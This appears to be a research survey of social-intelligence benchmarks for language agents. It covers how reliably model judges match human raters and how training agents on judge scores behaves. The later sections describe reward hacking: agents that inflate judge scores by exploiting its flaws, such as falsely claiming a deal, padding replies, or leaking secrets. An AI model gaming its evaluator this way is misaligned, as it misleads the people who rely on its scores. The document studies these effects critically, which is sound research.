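A model could have learned most of SOTOPIA's social rules from its training text. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether models can learn rules they could not have known in advance. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, where several scripted characters already follow an arbitrary rule. The 50 rules include staying out of a marked area, moving only on certain turns, queueing in a zigzag and reserving seats for one social group. Characters are physically able to break the rule, but a red X then appears on the offender for one step.

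The newcomer has 200 steps to pursue its own errands, watch the others and write down what it thinks the rule is. The researchers then freeze that belief and test the newcomer in new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the rule. To succeed, it must finish both of its errands, such as ordering and leaving, without ever breaking the rule.

| Model | Finished errands | Finished without a violation | The same, in an unfamiliar layout |
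|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |

Four small open models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. People reached 88%, but that figure counts only the best of about four people on each of 25 rules, so an average person would score lower.

When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct rule, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having worked out the rule rather than from failing to follow it. In tests on eight rules the model had mastered, the researchers gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, so it wasn't just copying the other characters.

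The models learned most from their own violations, less from other characters' violations and almost nothing from watching characters behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Other characters broke this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but the model dropped it only after receiving a penalty itself.

The set-up may have contributed to this. A model's prompt included a lasting record of the violations it had seen but only the last ten steps of everything else, so it could never see all 173 harmless moves at once. This limit doesn't explain why the model learned less from other characters' violations than from its own, since the record included both.

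Training a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and judge other characters' actions raised its success on unfamiliar rules from 0% to only 13.7% (seven of 51 test episodes). The trained model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

In SOTOPIA-TOM, each agent's prompt lists the facts it must not share, so the leaks were clearly not due to missing information. GPT-4o still revealed some of these facts, but its leak rate fell from 9.2% to 1.9% when ToM-Coach had the same model consider the other agents' intentions first. YS and colleagues also cite PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark in which models answered questions about privacy well but often violated it while carrying out tasks.

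The inmate episode is harder to classify. The SOTOPIA prompt that Zhou and colleagues published in 2024 lists a character's secret but has no instruction to keep it. If the earlier prompt was the same, the model playing Sasha had to infer from the word "secret" that it should keep the information hidden, and the transcript doesn't show whether it failed to infer this or decided that the secret was worth revealing.

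In NormGym, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most of the rules once it knew them but often failed to learn them from evidence it had seen. Prompting an agent to use what it already knows won't help if it has formed the wrong belief. NormGym's rules are arbitrary by design, so failing to learn them doesn't show a lack of social commonsense. Real disapproval is usually less obvious than a red X, which could make real norms harder to learn, but they often have a purpose that a newcomer can guess.

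Researchers could test the difference directly in SOTOPIA by pausing a conversation before an agent's next turn. They would ask a separate copy of the model what the partner knows and which facts the agent should keep secret, then let the original continue. If the copy answered wrongly, the model probably lacked the knowledge. If the copy answered correctly and the original then gave the secret away, the model had the knowledge but didn't use it.

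## How far model judges agree with people

A language model assigns SOTOPIA scores based on its reading of a transcript, so the scores are useful to the extent that the model is a reliable judge. "Reliable" can mean several things. Suppose a judge gives the buyer of the antique chair a 6 for goal completion after a sale at $85.

- Repeatability: does the judge give 6 again when it rereads the same transcript?
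- Ranking: does it place this buyer above and below the same other buyers as people do?
- Level: would people also give about 6, rather than 4?
- Human agreement: do people give the same score as each other?

A judge that gives every transcript a 6 is perfectly repeatable but can't rank them. If people disagree widely, a judge that differs from one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

### Repeating a score

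At temperature 0, a judge's scores for the same conversation should vary little, and averages over many episodes vary even less. Chen and colleagues ran SOTOPIA-Hard three times for each model and conversation format. Although each run produced new conversations, the average goal scores had standard deviations of only 0.03 to 0.15 across runs.

Individual judgements can vary much more. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-pro ranked four answers to the same request on behalf of a described person. Across 96 sets of answers, its repeated rankings agreed on 75.3% of the pairwise comparisons, on the winner in 56.3% of sets and on the complete order in 27.1%. Random rankings would agree about 50%, 25% and 4% of the time.

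A model judge can also give consistent ratings that are wrong. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five models the transcripts of 25 conversations between older adults and a robot. Each model rated every conversation five times from the robot's point of view. The repeated ratings were very consistent, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on which 1 means identical scores) of at least 0.82.

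The models' ratings of enjoyment correlated with people's own reports at 0.46 to 0.72. For comfort, the correlations were negative, from −0.44 to −0.67, so the models tended to give higher comfort ratings to people who had found the conversation stranger. Lockwood and colleagues think the models confused engagement with comfort. The correlations might also all be negative because of how the researchers reversed the "strange" question to measure comfort. Repeating the ratings could not have revealed either problem.

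### The 2023 validation

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with human ratings on 222 episodes. Models played both characters in 180 of them, and at least one person played in the other 42. The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Of 235 applicants, 43 passed a paid trial. The researchers rejected applicants whose scores correlated poorly with the researchers' own, and two team members read the applicants' written reasons. Two raters then gave each episode all seven ratings and explained each one. The researchers reviewed the quarter of each batch with the lowest agreement and had episodes rated again if the explanations did not follow the guidelines.

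This screening removed careless raters, but it also favoured people who read the scales as the researchers did. Other studies have used raters even closer to the research team. For *Sotopia-RL*, four in-house annotators first scored the same five conversations and discussed their differences. Such preparation probably makes raters agree more with each other, but they may then read the scales differently from people who haven't had it.

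The table gives the correlations between the model judges and the raters' average scores. The last two columns cover characters played by models.

| Rating | GPT-4, characters played by models | GPT-4, characters played by people | GPT-4 with detailed scoring guidance | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
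| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | −0.59 | Undefined |
| Secret | 0.22 | Undefined | 0.03 | Undefined |

GPT-4's scores correlated most strongly with human ratings on goal completion, at 0.71. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, GPT-4 and the raters would put two randomly chosen performances in the same order about 75% of the time. For knowledge, where the correlation was 0.33, they would agree on the order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

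When people played the characters, the correlation for goals stayed high, but most of the others fell. Zhou and colleagues write that all the others fell, but in their table the correlation for social rules rises from 0.33 to 0.42. These figures come from a small sample. With 60 human performances, for example, the 95% confidence interval around the goal correlation of 0.78 would run from about 0.66 to 0.86, so it is not clear that GPT-4 judged goal completion better for people than for models.

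Some correlations are undefined because a correlation requires both sets of scores to vary. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 gave every human player 0 for secrets, so the correlation with the raters' scores can't be calculated.

The detailed guidance, which explained each range of scores, left the goal correlation unchanged and lowered several others. Zhou and colleagues describe the overall effect as slight, but the correlation for social rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59. Few performances broke a social rule, so a handful of scores could have caused that drop.

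Llama 2 agreed with people much less than GPT-4 did. Its correlation with human ratings on the goal dimension was 0.24, an early sign that evidence for one model judge doesn't automatically apply to another.

The sample also mixed good performances with very poor ones, and the human raters' average goal scores for GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat were about three points apart. Part of the 0.71 therefore reflects the judge's ability to tell a competent conversation from one that broke down. If all the agents were competent, and the spread of human scores halved while the judge's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.45. Researchers comparing two similar modern agents have the harder task of telling competent conversations apart.

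### How often people agree

For each rating, Zhou and colleagues grouped the 11 possible scores into five bins of equal width and calculated a *free-marginal kappa*. This version of κ assumes that raters who guess would use every bin equally often. With *k* bins, chance agreement is 1/*k*, so

κ = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *P* is the share of cases in which two raters chose the same bin. For five bins, this gives *P* = 0.2 + 0.8κ. The κ for goal completion was 0.382, so

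*P* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.382 = 0.506.

The two raters therefore chose the same bin about 51% of the time. For relationship, κ was 0.161, which gives 33% by the same calculation. The next table shows the result for every rating, along with the pairwise agreement that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Rating | κ with five bins | Same bin, calculated from κ | Pairwise agreement in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
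| Secret | 0.950 | 96% | 76.6% |
| Social rules | 0.746 | 80% | 81.4% |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.714 | 77% | 97.1% |
| Goal completion | 0.382 | 51% | 91.6% |
| Knowledge | 0.368 | 49% | 74.6% |
| Believability | 0.200 | 36% | 78.6% |
| Relationship | 0.161 | 33% | 94.9% |

The last two columns can't be based on the same definition of agreement. For relationship, 94.9% is nearly three times the 33% calculated from κ. Counting scores a point or two apart as agreement could explain that gap, but it would hardly explain why the figure for secrets is lower than the one calculated from κ. The paper's average pairwise agreement of 84.85% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two raters usually gave the same score.

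The bins exaggerate some disagreements. If the borders on the relationship scale fall at −3, −1, 1 and 3, scores of 0 and 1 count as a disagreement, while 1 and 2 count as an agreement. Many relationship scores are close to these values, so small differences of opinion could produce the low κ. Wider bins raise agreement somewhat. With three bins, κ for goal completion rises to 0.503, which means that two raters still agreed only 67% of the time on whether an agent's success was roughly low, medium or high.

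Zhou and colleagues describe overall agreement among human raters as moderate, based on an average κ of 0.503. That average is much higher because of strong agreement on secrets, social rules and financial benefits, where most performances score at or near zero. The average κ for the other four dimensions is only 0.28.

### Why rare violations make agreement look good

People agreed almost perfectly with each other when scoring secrets, but GPT-4's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with theirs. High agreement and low correlation can occur together when nearly every score is zero.

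Two raters might check 100 performances for serious leaks and each flag three, with no overlap. Their raw agreement is 94%, because neither flagged the other 94. The free-marginal κ with five bins is (0.94 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.925, which looks excellent. But the correlation between their scores is about −0.03, because one rater's flags don't help predict the other's.

The formula gives a high κ here because it sets chance agreement at 20%. Two raters who each give zero 97% of the time would agree about 94% of the time by chance. A κ based on how often the raters actually gave each score would be about −0.03, the same as the correlation.

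The high κ does not show whether the human raters in 2023 agreed on the leaks as well as on the zeros. For rare violations, it would be more useful to know how often a second rater confirms a violation found by the first, and how often the judge finds a violation that people found. A random sample of episodes may contain too few violations to measure either, so researchers would have to add episodes in which agents lied or revealed a secret.

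### Too generous, but unevenly

When GPT-4 and people disagreed, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores. Zhou and colleagues found that its scores for secrets and social rules were far above the range between the two human scores. Its other scores usually fell inside or very near that range.

SOTOPIA reports that more than 74% of GPT-4's scores were within one standard deviation of the human scores. This is weak evidence of agreement, because about 68% of scores in any normal distribution fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

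The average scores show a larger problem with believability. The table gives the judge's average minus the human raters' average for three of the agents tested in 2023.

| Rating | GPT-4 as agent | GPT-3.5 as agent | Llama-2-70b-chat as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 1.65 | 2.35 | 3.82 |
| Goal completion | 0.32 | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| Knowledge | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Social rules | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
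| Financial and material benefits | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Secret | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Relationship | 0.08 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| **Overall score** | **0.50** | **0.75** | **1.04** |

People rated only a sample of the conversations, so the differences are approximate. Even so, GPT-4's and people's scores for Llama-2's believability differ by nearly four points on a ten-point scale. GPT-4's scores could still fall within the human range because the raters often disagreed about believability. If two raters gave 3 and 9, for example, any score between those would be within the range.

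On the relationship dimension, the average scores nearly match even though individual raters seldom chose the same bin. Averaging cancels out random differences between raters but not a consistent tendency to score too high, so running more episodes makes the average more precise without correcting the judge's leniency.

Uneven leniency also shrinks the differences between agents. GPT-4 led Llama-2 by 1.33 overall on the human scores but by only 0.79 on the judge's, so the judge ranked the two correctly but understated the gap by about 40%. If a judge is especially lenient toward one agent's fluent style, the same problem could reverse a close ranking.

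Researchers may have to choose between a judge whose scores correlate better with people's and one whose scores are closer to people's in absolute terms. *APRiL* (2026), a benchmark of social awareness in Chinese, compared judges with three human evaluators on two tasks. On one task, Gemini's scores had a higher correlation with the evaluators' scores than those of another model, Luna, but differed from them by more. The researchers chose Luna, which had the smallest differences on both tasks and correlations of 0.798 and 0.874.

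### Newer comparisons with people

*Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with people as judges of episodes adapted from SOTOPIA. The benchmark makes one agent hard to understand by having it speak vaguely, follow different cultural conventions or express emotion at the expense of information. Two new five-point ratings measure how far the agents resolved their confusion and how well they understood each other.

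Three people rated each of 120 conversations. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.80 for confusion and 0.79 for mutual understanding. The average of the three people's ratings had a reliability of 0.77 and 0.79, and the paper's statistics imply 0.52 and 0.56 for a single rater. A fourth person's scores would correlate at roughly 0.63 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. On these two ratings, GPT-4o's scores probably correlated with the group's more strongly than another person's would have.

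The conversations were fairly easy to rank, however. People gave ordinary conversations an average of 3.84 for mutual understanding and the disrupted ones between 1.71 and 2.25, so a judge could get much of the correlation by noticing the disruption. GPT-4o also rated the ordinary conversations too highly, with an average of 4.47. Its ratings fell by 2.66 points from ordinary to vague conversations, compared with 2.13 for people, which overstated the harm by a quarter. The comparison with people covers only the two new ratings, so it doesn't validate GPT-4o's scores for goal completion.

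In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 25 simulated characters whose emotions carry over from one encounter to the next. Linguists with graduate-level training rated a sample using a detailed scoring guide. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (also 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement), was 0.806 for believability and 0.871 for emotional continuity. This is much higher than the κ of 0.20 for believability in 2023. The raters' expertise and the guide may have contributed to the increase, but the change of measure may have too, because α can give partial credit for near misses and the 2023 κ cannot.

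The paper also reports an α of 0.825 for three people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together. Four raters form six pairs, three of which contain only people, so the figure partly measures how well people agree with each other. The people's scores correlated at 0.940 with each other, while the average correlation in the comparison with the judge was 0.805. For believability, α was 0.732 with the judge, compared with 0.806 for people alone.

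Fu and colleagues found lower agreement on communication because of a *ceiling effect*, in which the judge's scores bunch near the top of the scale. If most conversations get a 9 or 10, the scores don't separate good ones from excellent ones. The researchers left social rules out of the agreement figures because the sample contained almost no violations.

Model judges do worse when they must assess reasoning as well as results. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) studied ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Three of the researchers and GPT-4o read 162 turns and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each move fitted the agent's stated reasoning and whether that reasoning fitted its assigned attitude (greedy, fair or selfless).

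GPT-4o's answers had an average correlation of 0.28 with people's. The correlation was 0.52 for whether an offer fitted the reasoning behind it, but 0.03 for whether the receiving player's reasoning fitted that player's attitude. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to *outcome bias*: GPT-4o often approved incoherent reasoning when the final decision looked right. People also found the questions about attitude difficult. Their chance-corrected agreement on those questions was 0.26 and 0.38, compared with at least 0.75 on whether moves fitted the reasoning, so the near-zero correlation partly reflects disagreement among people.

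In SOTOPIA, outcome bias should do little harm to the goal rating, which mostly concerns the outcome, but it could distort believability and the other ratings that depend on how an agent behaved. A result in *SocialGym* (2026) fits this concern. Qwen3.8-27B rated players on all seven SOTOPIA dimensions in 4,588 game episodes. When two players in a game received different rewards, the one with the higher reward usually had the higher judge score. The average agreement was 92.5%, with ties counted as half.

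Across ten models, the judge's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with a rating based on competitive results, and 0.95 when the goal rating was left out. This agreement is not surprising, because the judge could read the outcomes in the transcript. Good players may also be better communicators, or the judge may rate winners higher on everything else. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and it measures agreement with game results rather than with people.

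Other recent model judges have matched human experts less than half the time. *SocialArena* (2026) had models choose one of four preference labels for social tasks and compared their choices with human experts'. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max matched 42.8% to 44.7% of the experts' labels, compared with 25% for guessing. Their written critiques were close enough to the experts' in only 15.8% to 25.0% of cases. These judges chose labels instead of scoring whole SOTOPIA episodes, so the result doesn't contradict the 0.71 for goals, but it weakens the assumption that newer models must be good judges of social behaviour.

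### New judges, old evidence

Researchers still cite the 2023 figures to justify using judges that Zhou and colleagues never tested. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-4o as their main judge, citing the original comparison of GPT models with people. They also rescored their results with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-70B. All three judges gave higher scores to the agent Wang and colleagues trained than to one trained with a more standard method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two extra judges had not been validated against people in SOTOPIA and treat those judges' scores as supplementary evidence.

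The same caution applies to GPT-4o. The 2023 judge was a fixed version of GPT-4 from June of that year, and a later model with a similar name can score differently. GPT-4o may well be a better judge, but GPT-4's correlation of 0.71 doesn't show that it is.

Recent papers use judges that differ even more from the models whose agreement with people was tested. Gong and colleagues used Qwen3.8-Max in *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery*, and *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* uses DeepSeek-v4-pro. Neither model comes from OpenAI, which made GPT-4. Both are much stronger than the models of 2023 and should follow a conversation better, but how many points they deduct for a missed target or a small lie doesn't depend on strength alone.

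Studies of DeepSeek-v4-pro as a judge on other tasks report very different results. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) compared its pass-or-fail decisions with people's on 100 answers from each of two benchmarks. The model agreed with people on 98% of the answers from one benchmark (κ = 0.95) and 96% from the other (κ = 0.89).

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, by contrast, DeepSeek's agreement with people was limited. On average, people ranked a random baseline's answers last, while DeepSeek ranked them first. DeepSeek's preference was slight, though, with average ranks for the four kinds of answer ranging only from 2.42 to 2.56. The human raters also disagreed substantially with each other. Still, SOTOPIA's ratings are probably more like these subjective rankings than like a pass-or-fail check, so the 98% figure gives little reason to trust them.

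Switching the judge to a newer version of the same model can change the scores. *ZifaMem* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI companions, replaced its DeepSeek-v3.1 judge with DeepSeek-v4 and rescored 4,096 items three times. The direction of the difference stayed the same in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the differences in the four that flipped were close to the judge's noise level. DeepSeek-v4 was consistently stricter on several ratings, and the researchers warn against comparing its absolute scores with the earlier ones.

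For SOTOPIA, large differences between agents are therefore likely to survive a change of judge, but small ones may not.

### Averaging several judges

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, including a preference for its own writing. Fu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for this reason. The rank correlations between the judges ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 and averaged 0.895.

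Despite this agreement, relying on one judge could have changed some of the paper's conclusions. Adding lasting emotions to characters run by Grok-4 raised emotional continuity by 29.7% according to Claude and 10.4% according to DeepSeek, but lowered it by 6.4% according to GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.1 as the only judge, the paper would have reported that the method made Grok-4 worse on this measure.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If each of *n* judges has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two judges' errors correlate at *r*, the error of their average has standard deviation

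σ√[(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*].

If one judge's error has standard deviation σ, the average of three judges with unrelated errors has an error of 0.58σ. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it is 0.82σ, so going from one judge to three removes only 18% of the error. Adding more such judges could never bring it below 0.71σ. High correlations between the judges' scores can't be used to tell which case applies, because judges also agree when they make the same mistakes.

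Averaging the scores of several judges does not reduce a bias they all share. All five models in the study by Lockwood and colleagues got comfort backwards, so their average would have been backwards too. Likewise, if every judge on a panel overlooked polite lies, the panel would consistently give a liar a good score for social rules.

Averaging judges' scores also doesn't establish how high the scores should be. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, three judges gave the small model an average goal score of 3.17, but without the strictest judge, Kimi K2.6, the average would have been 3.55. Panel averages, like scores from a single judge, are therefore comparable only if the judging setup stays the same.

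Human scores are still needed to detect errors that model judges share and to calibrate the level of their scores. The 222 episodes from 2023 already have human scores, so researchers could easily run any new judge on those transcripts and report its correlation with the human scores and average difference from them for each rating. Testing how well a judge distinguishes today's more capable agents would require people to rate a new sample of episodes, preferably with more than two raters per episode and extra cases of lying and leaked secrets. The sample should also include agents trained on the judge's scores, since they may have learned to exploit its errors.

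## What happens when agents are trained on the judge's scores

Training agents on a judge's scores makes the behaviour it scores highly more common, including behaviour it overrates. When the scores are used only to evaluate finished conversations, the judge's errors don't change how agents behave. Raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the measure, instead of getting better at the task, is called *reward hacking*.

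Suppose 1% of untrained buyers in the antique chair sale say "Great, $80 it is" when the seller hasn't agreed, and the judge wrongly adds 5 points each time. This raises the average goal score by only 0.05, so the judge's scores can still track people's closely. If training raises that share to 40%, the same flaw adds 2 points to the average. The earlier comparison with people included too few of these conversations to reveal the flaw, although the judge already had it.

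Training on the best-scored conversations can also inflate scores even if the agent doesn't learn to fool the judge, because the judge overrated some of those conversations. In 2023, GPT-4's goal scores correlated with people's at 0.71. If both sets of scores have the same spread and a roughly linear relation, people would rate conversations that GPT-4 scored 2 points above average only about 1.4 points above average. An agent that learned to reproduce those conversations exactly would gain 2 points on GPT-4's scores but only about 1.4 on people's.

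### Sotopia-π: learning from highly rated conversations

In 2024, Sotopia-π trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes new tasks from short prompts such as "travel without food". The researchers reuse SOTOPIA's 40 characters but don't check the tasks by hand.
2. GPT-4 plays both characters in 100 tasks, ten times each, and then rates how far each character achieved its goal.
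3. Mistral-7B learns to predict GPT-4's next action in the highly rated conversations. This is *behaviour cloning*. For each task, the filter always keeps the two best performances of each character.
4. The cloned model plays both characters itself and trains on the top 20% of its own conversations for each task. The paper calls this *self-reinforcement*.

GPT-4 wrote the tasks, supplied the examples and graded the results. To test the agents, the researchers paired each one with GPT-3.5 on SOTOPIA-Hard. GPT-4 and human raters then scored the same 28 conversations per agent.

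| Agent | Goal score from the judge | Goal score from human raters | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The judge scored the fully trained model 0.18 points below GPT-4, while people scored it 0.96 points below. Training raised the model's score by 2.46 points when the judge rated it, but by only 1.40 when people did. The judge's gap between the two models was wider on a larger set of 140 hard conversations, where it gave the trained model 5.34 and GPT-4 5.92.

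Most of the extra gap appeared with behaviour cloning. The judge overrated GPT-4 itself by only 0.64, so a simple preference for GPT-4's style doesn't explain it. Perhaps the small model learned to sound like GPT-4 without learning to get the same results, and the judge rewarded the sound, but the experiment did not test this.

Human raters still scored the trained agent higher than the untrained model, by 2.05 points for believability, 1.91 for relationship, 1.11 for social rules and 0.91 overall, all statistically significant. The gain in goal score narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), and GPT-4's remaining lead could be due to chance (p = 0.213). The fall in correlation from 0.76 to 0.58 could also be due to chance, given only 28 conversations per agent.

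The gap in the overall score was almost the same before training (0.84) and after (0.85), even though the judge's errors on individual dimensions changed. The judge overrated believability by 3.00 points before training and 1.91 after, while its errors for goals and knowledge grew.

Human raters gave the agent's partner, GPT-3.5, an average of 2.98 for achieving its own goals when it faced the untrained model and 5.55 when it faced the trained one. The partner gained more from the training than the agent did, and ended up ahead of it. GPT-3.5 scored only 3.64 against GPT-4. The trained model had therefore probably become better at reaching agreements, partly by conceding, much like the agents that other researchers trained on single-author scripts.

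Sotopia-π also reports safer behaviour. In a task where the agent's goal was to injure someone, the trained model expressed an intention to do so 44% of the time, compared with 100% for the untrained one. The evidence is weak because it comes from one task with nine conversations per model.

### Sotopia-RL: scoring single utterances

A score for a whole conversation doesn't identify which messages helped. A buyer may ask a clever question, make a poor offer and still get the chair, and training on the whole conversation reinforces both moves. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) therefore asks GPT-4o to read each finished conversation and rate how much every utterance mattered to the result. The reward for utterance *t* is

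*r*ₜ = *G* × *A*ₜ,

where *G* is the score for the whole conversation and *A*ₜ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of the utterance. In a conversation with a goal score of 9, an utterance of importance ⅓ earns 3 and one of importance 1 earns 9.

The method does this separately for goal completion, relationship and knowledge. It rescales each set of rewards to run from 0 to 1 within the conversation, then averages the three. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict this average from the conversation up to that point, since the rest of the conversation is unknown during training. The agent first learns to imitate GPT-4o. It then writes 16 possible replies at each point in a conversation, and training makes it more likely to produce those that the reward model scores above the group's average.

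Training on GPT-4o's ratings improved on behaviour cloning only when GPT-4o saw the whole conversation before rating each utterance. The agent trained on those ratings scored 7.81 for goals on SOTOPIA-Hard, compared with 6.76 for behaviour cloning alone. When GPT-4o rated each utterance without seeing what came next, the trained agent scored 6.69. Human annotators broadly agreed with GPT-4o's importance ratings. On 20 conversations, four annotators' ratings correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with GPT-4o's and at 0.72 to 0.93 with each other's.

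These scores come from conversations with the cloned model. With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 7.17 on the hard tasks and 8.31 on all tasks, compared with 6.97 and 8.19 for GPT-4o itself.

The paper argues that the improvement isn't reward hacking, since it persists when other models replace the judge or the partner. The table gives the gain in goal score over behaviour cloning on the hard tasks.

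| Model | Gain with this model as judge | Gain with this model as partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4 | 1.49 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Cloned Qwen2.5-7B | Not tested | 0.99 |

The first column makes it unlikely that the agent merely exploits a quirk of GPT-4o, but it can't rule out a weakness that all five judges share, such as overrating long, warm and confident messages. The results in the second column are too inconsistent to fully support the argument. With Claude as the partner, the goal score rose by only 0.17 and the overall score fell from 3.35 to 3.24.

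Human scores are a better test. Two annotators from the research team scored each of 28 hard conversations per method without knowing which method had produced it.

| Training method | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, on the same base model | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Utterance rewards for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Utterance rewards for all three ratings | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

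Human raters ranked the three methods in the same order as the judge, which gives some support to the paper's claim. But adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised the judge's scores by 0.60 points and the human raters' scores by only 0.09. The full improvement over Sotopia-π was 0.97 points in the judge's scores and 0.48 in the human raters'.

These comparisons are rough. GPT-4o's averages match its results on the full hard set, while people rated only a sample. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.5, two averages, each over 28 conversations, would have to differ by about 1.3 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The human evaluation therefore doesn't show whether the combined reward makes a better agent.

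GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with people's for the full method (0.866) than for Sotopia-π (0.674), even though the average gap between GPT-4o's scores and people's was larger for the full method.

Training also had two side effects. The average utterance grew from 37 words after behaviour cloning to 77 after the full training, and the average conversation grew from 14.4 turns to 19.6. *Sotopia-RL* presents this as richer engagement, but SOTOPIA stops conversations at 20 turns, so most conversations after the full training presumably ran until the software cut them off.

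The agent also became less discreet. On all tasks, its secret rating fell from −0.09 to −0.61, and versions with other weights fell as low as −1.31. The reward included sharing knowledge and building rapport but not keeping secrets, and telling a secret can help with the first two. The overall score still rose, from 3.55 to 3.94.

### SAVOIR: dividing the credit

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced GPT-4o's importance ratings with the *Shapley value*, a calculation from game theory. It divides a joint result among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join.

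Suppose the chair buyer says "I can pay cash today" and "Would you take $80?" To value any combination of these utterances, the method removes the others and the partner's replies, has models finish the conversation twice, and averages the judge's scores. Suppose the average is 5 with neither utterance, 6 with only the cash offer, 7 with only the price question, and 9 with both.

| Order of joining | Added by the cash offer | Added by the price |
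|---|---|---|
| Cash offer first | 6 − 5 = 1 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Price first | 9 − 7 = 2 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **1.5** | **2.5** |

The two values add up to 4, the whole improvement from 5 to 9. The price gets more credit, but the cash offer gets some because it makes the price easier to accept. A conversation with 16 utterances has 65,536 possible combinations, so Feng and colleagues sample 98 of them and estimate the values by regression.

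The method then rescales the values within each conversation to run from 0 to 10, which undoes part of this division. In the chair example, the cash offer would get 0 and the price 10, although both helped. In one of the paper's own examples, a closing remark with a positive value of 0.3 also gets 0.

Feng and colleagues report a goal score of 7.18 on the hard tasks with GPT-4o as partner, 7.5% above the 6.68 they got when they reran Sotopia-RL. The published Sotopia-RL score is 7.17, so nearly all of the improvement depends on using the rerun as the baseline. For agents playing copies of themselves on all tasks, they list Sotopia-RL at 7.80 for goals and 3.55 overall, exactly the figures that the original paper gives for behaviour cloning. That paper gives Sotopia-RL 8.57 and 3.94 with the cloned model as partner, so the figures Feng and colleagues list may be a copying error.

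In the paper's own set-up, both parts of the method helped. Simulating future conversations without Shapley values gave a score of 6.89, and using Shapley values without simulations gave 6.96.

Five expert annotators compared SAVOIR with Sotopia-RL on 14 hard scenarios. They rated SAVOIR's replies as more strategic (4.06 out of 5, against 3.41) and judged its division of credit fairer in 67.1% of comparisons, against 15.7% for Sotopia-RL. They did not rate goal completion, so their ratings can't confirm the main result. Shapley values also can't correct the judge's total score for a conversation. If that score is too high, they spread the excess over the utterances.

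### SocialRL: training over whole conversations

Sotopia-RL updates the agent one reply at a time. *SocialRL* (2026) instead has the agent play out the whole conversation and learn from everything that follows each reply. A separate network estimates how much reward is still to come, so training can credit a reply that leaves the agent in a better position than expected.

After every turn, a model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities: progress towards the goal, strategy, attention to the partner's feelings, staying in character, coherence and the quality of the turn itself. The score for each quality is the share of criteria that the reply passes. The weights shift from rapport early on to progress in the middle and a balanced ending. The reward is

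0.3 × the weighted turn score, plus the score for the final result on the last turn.

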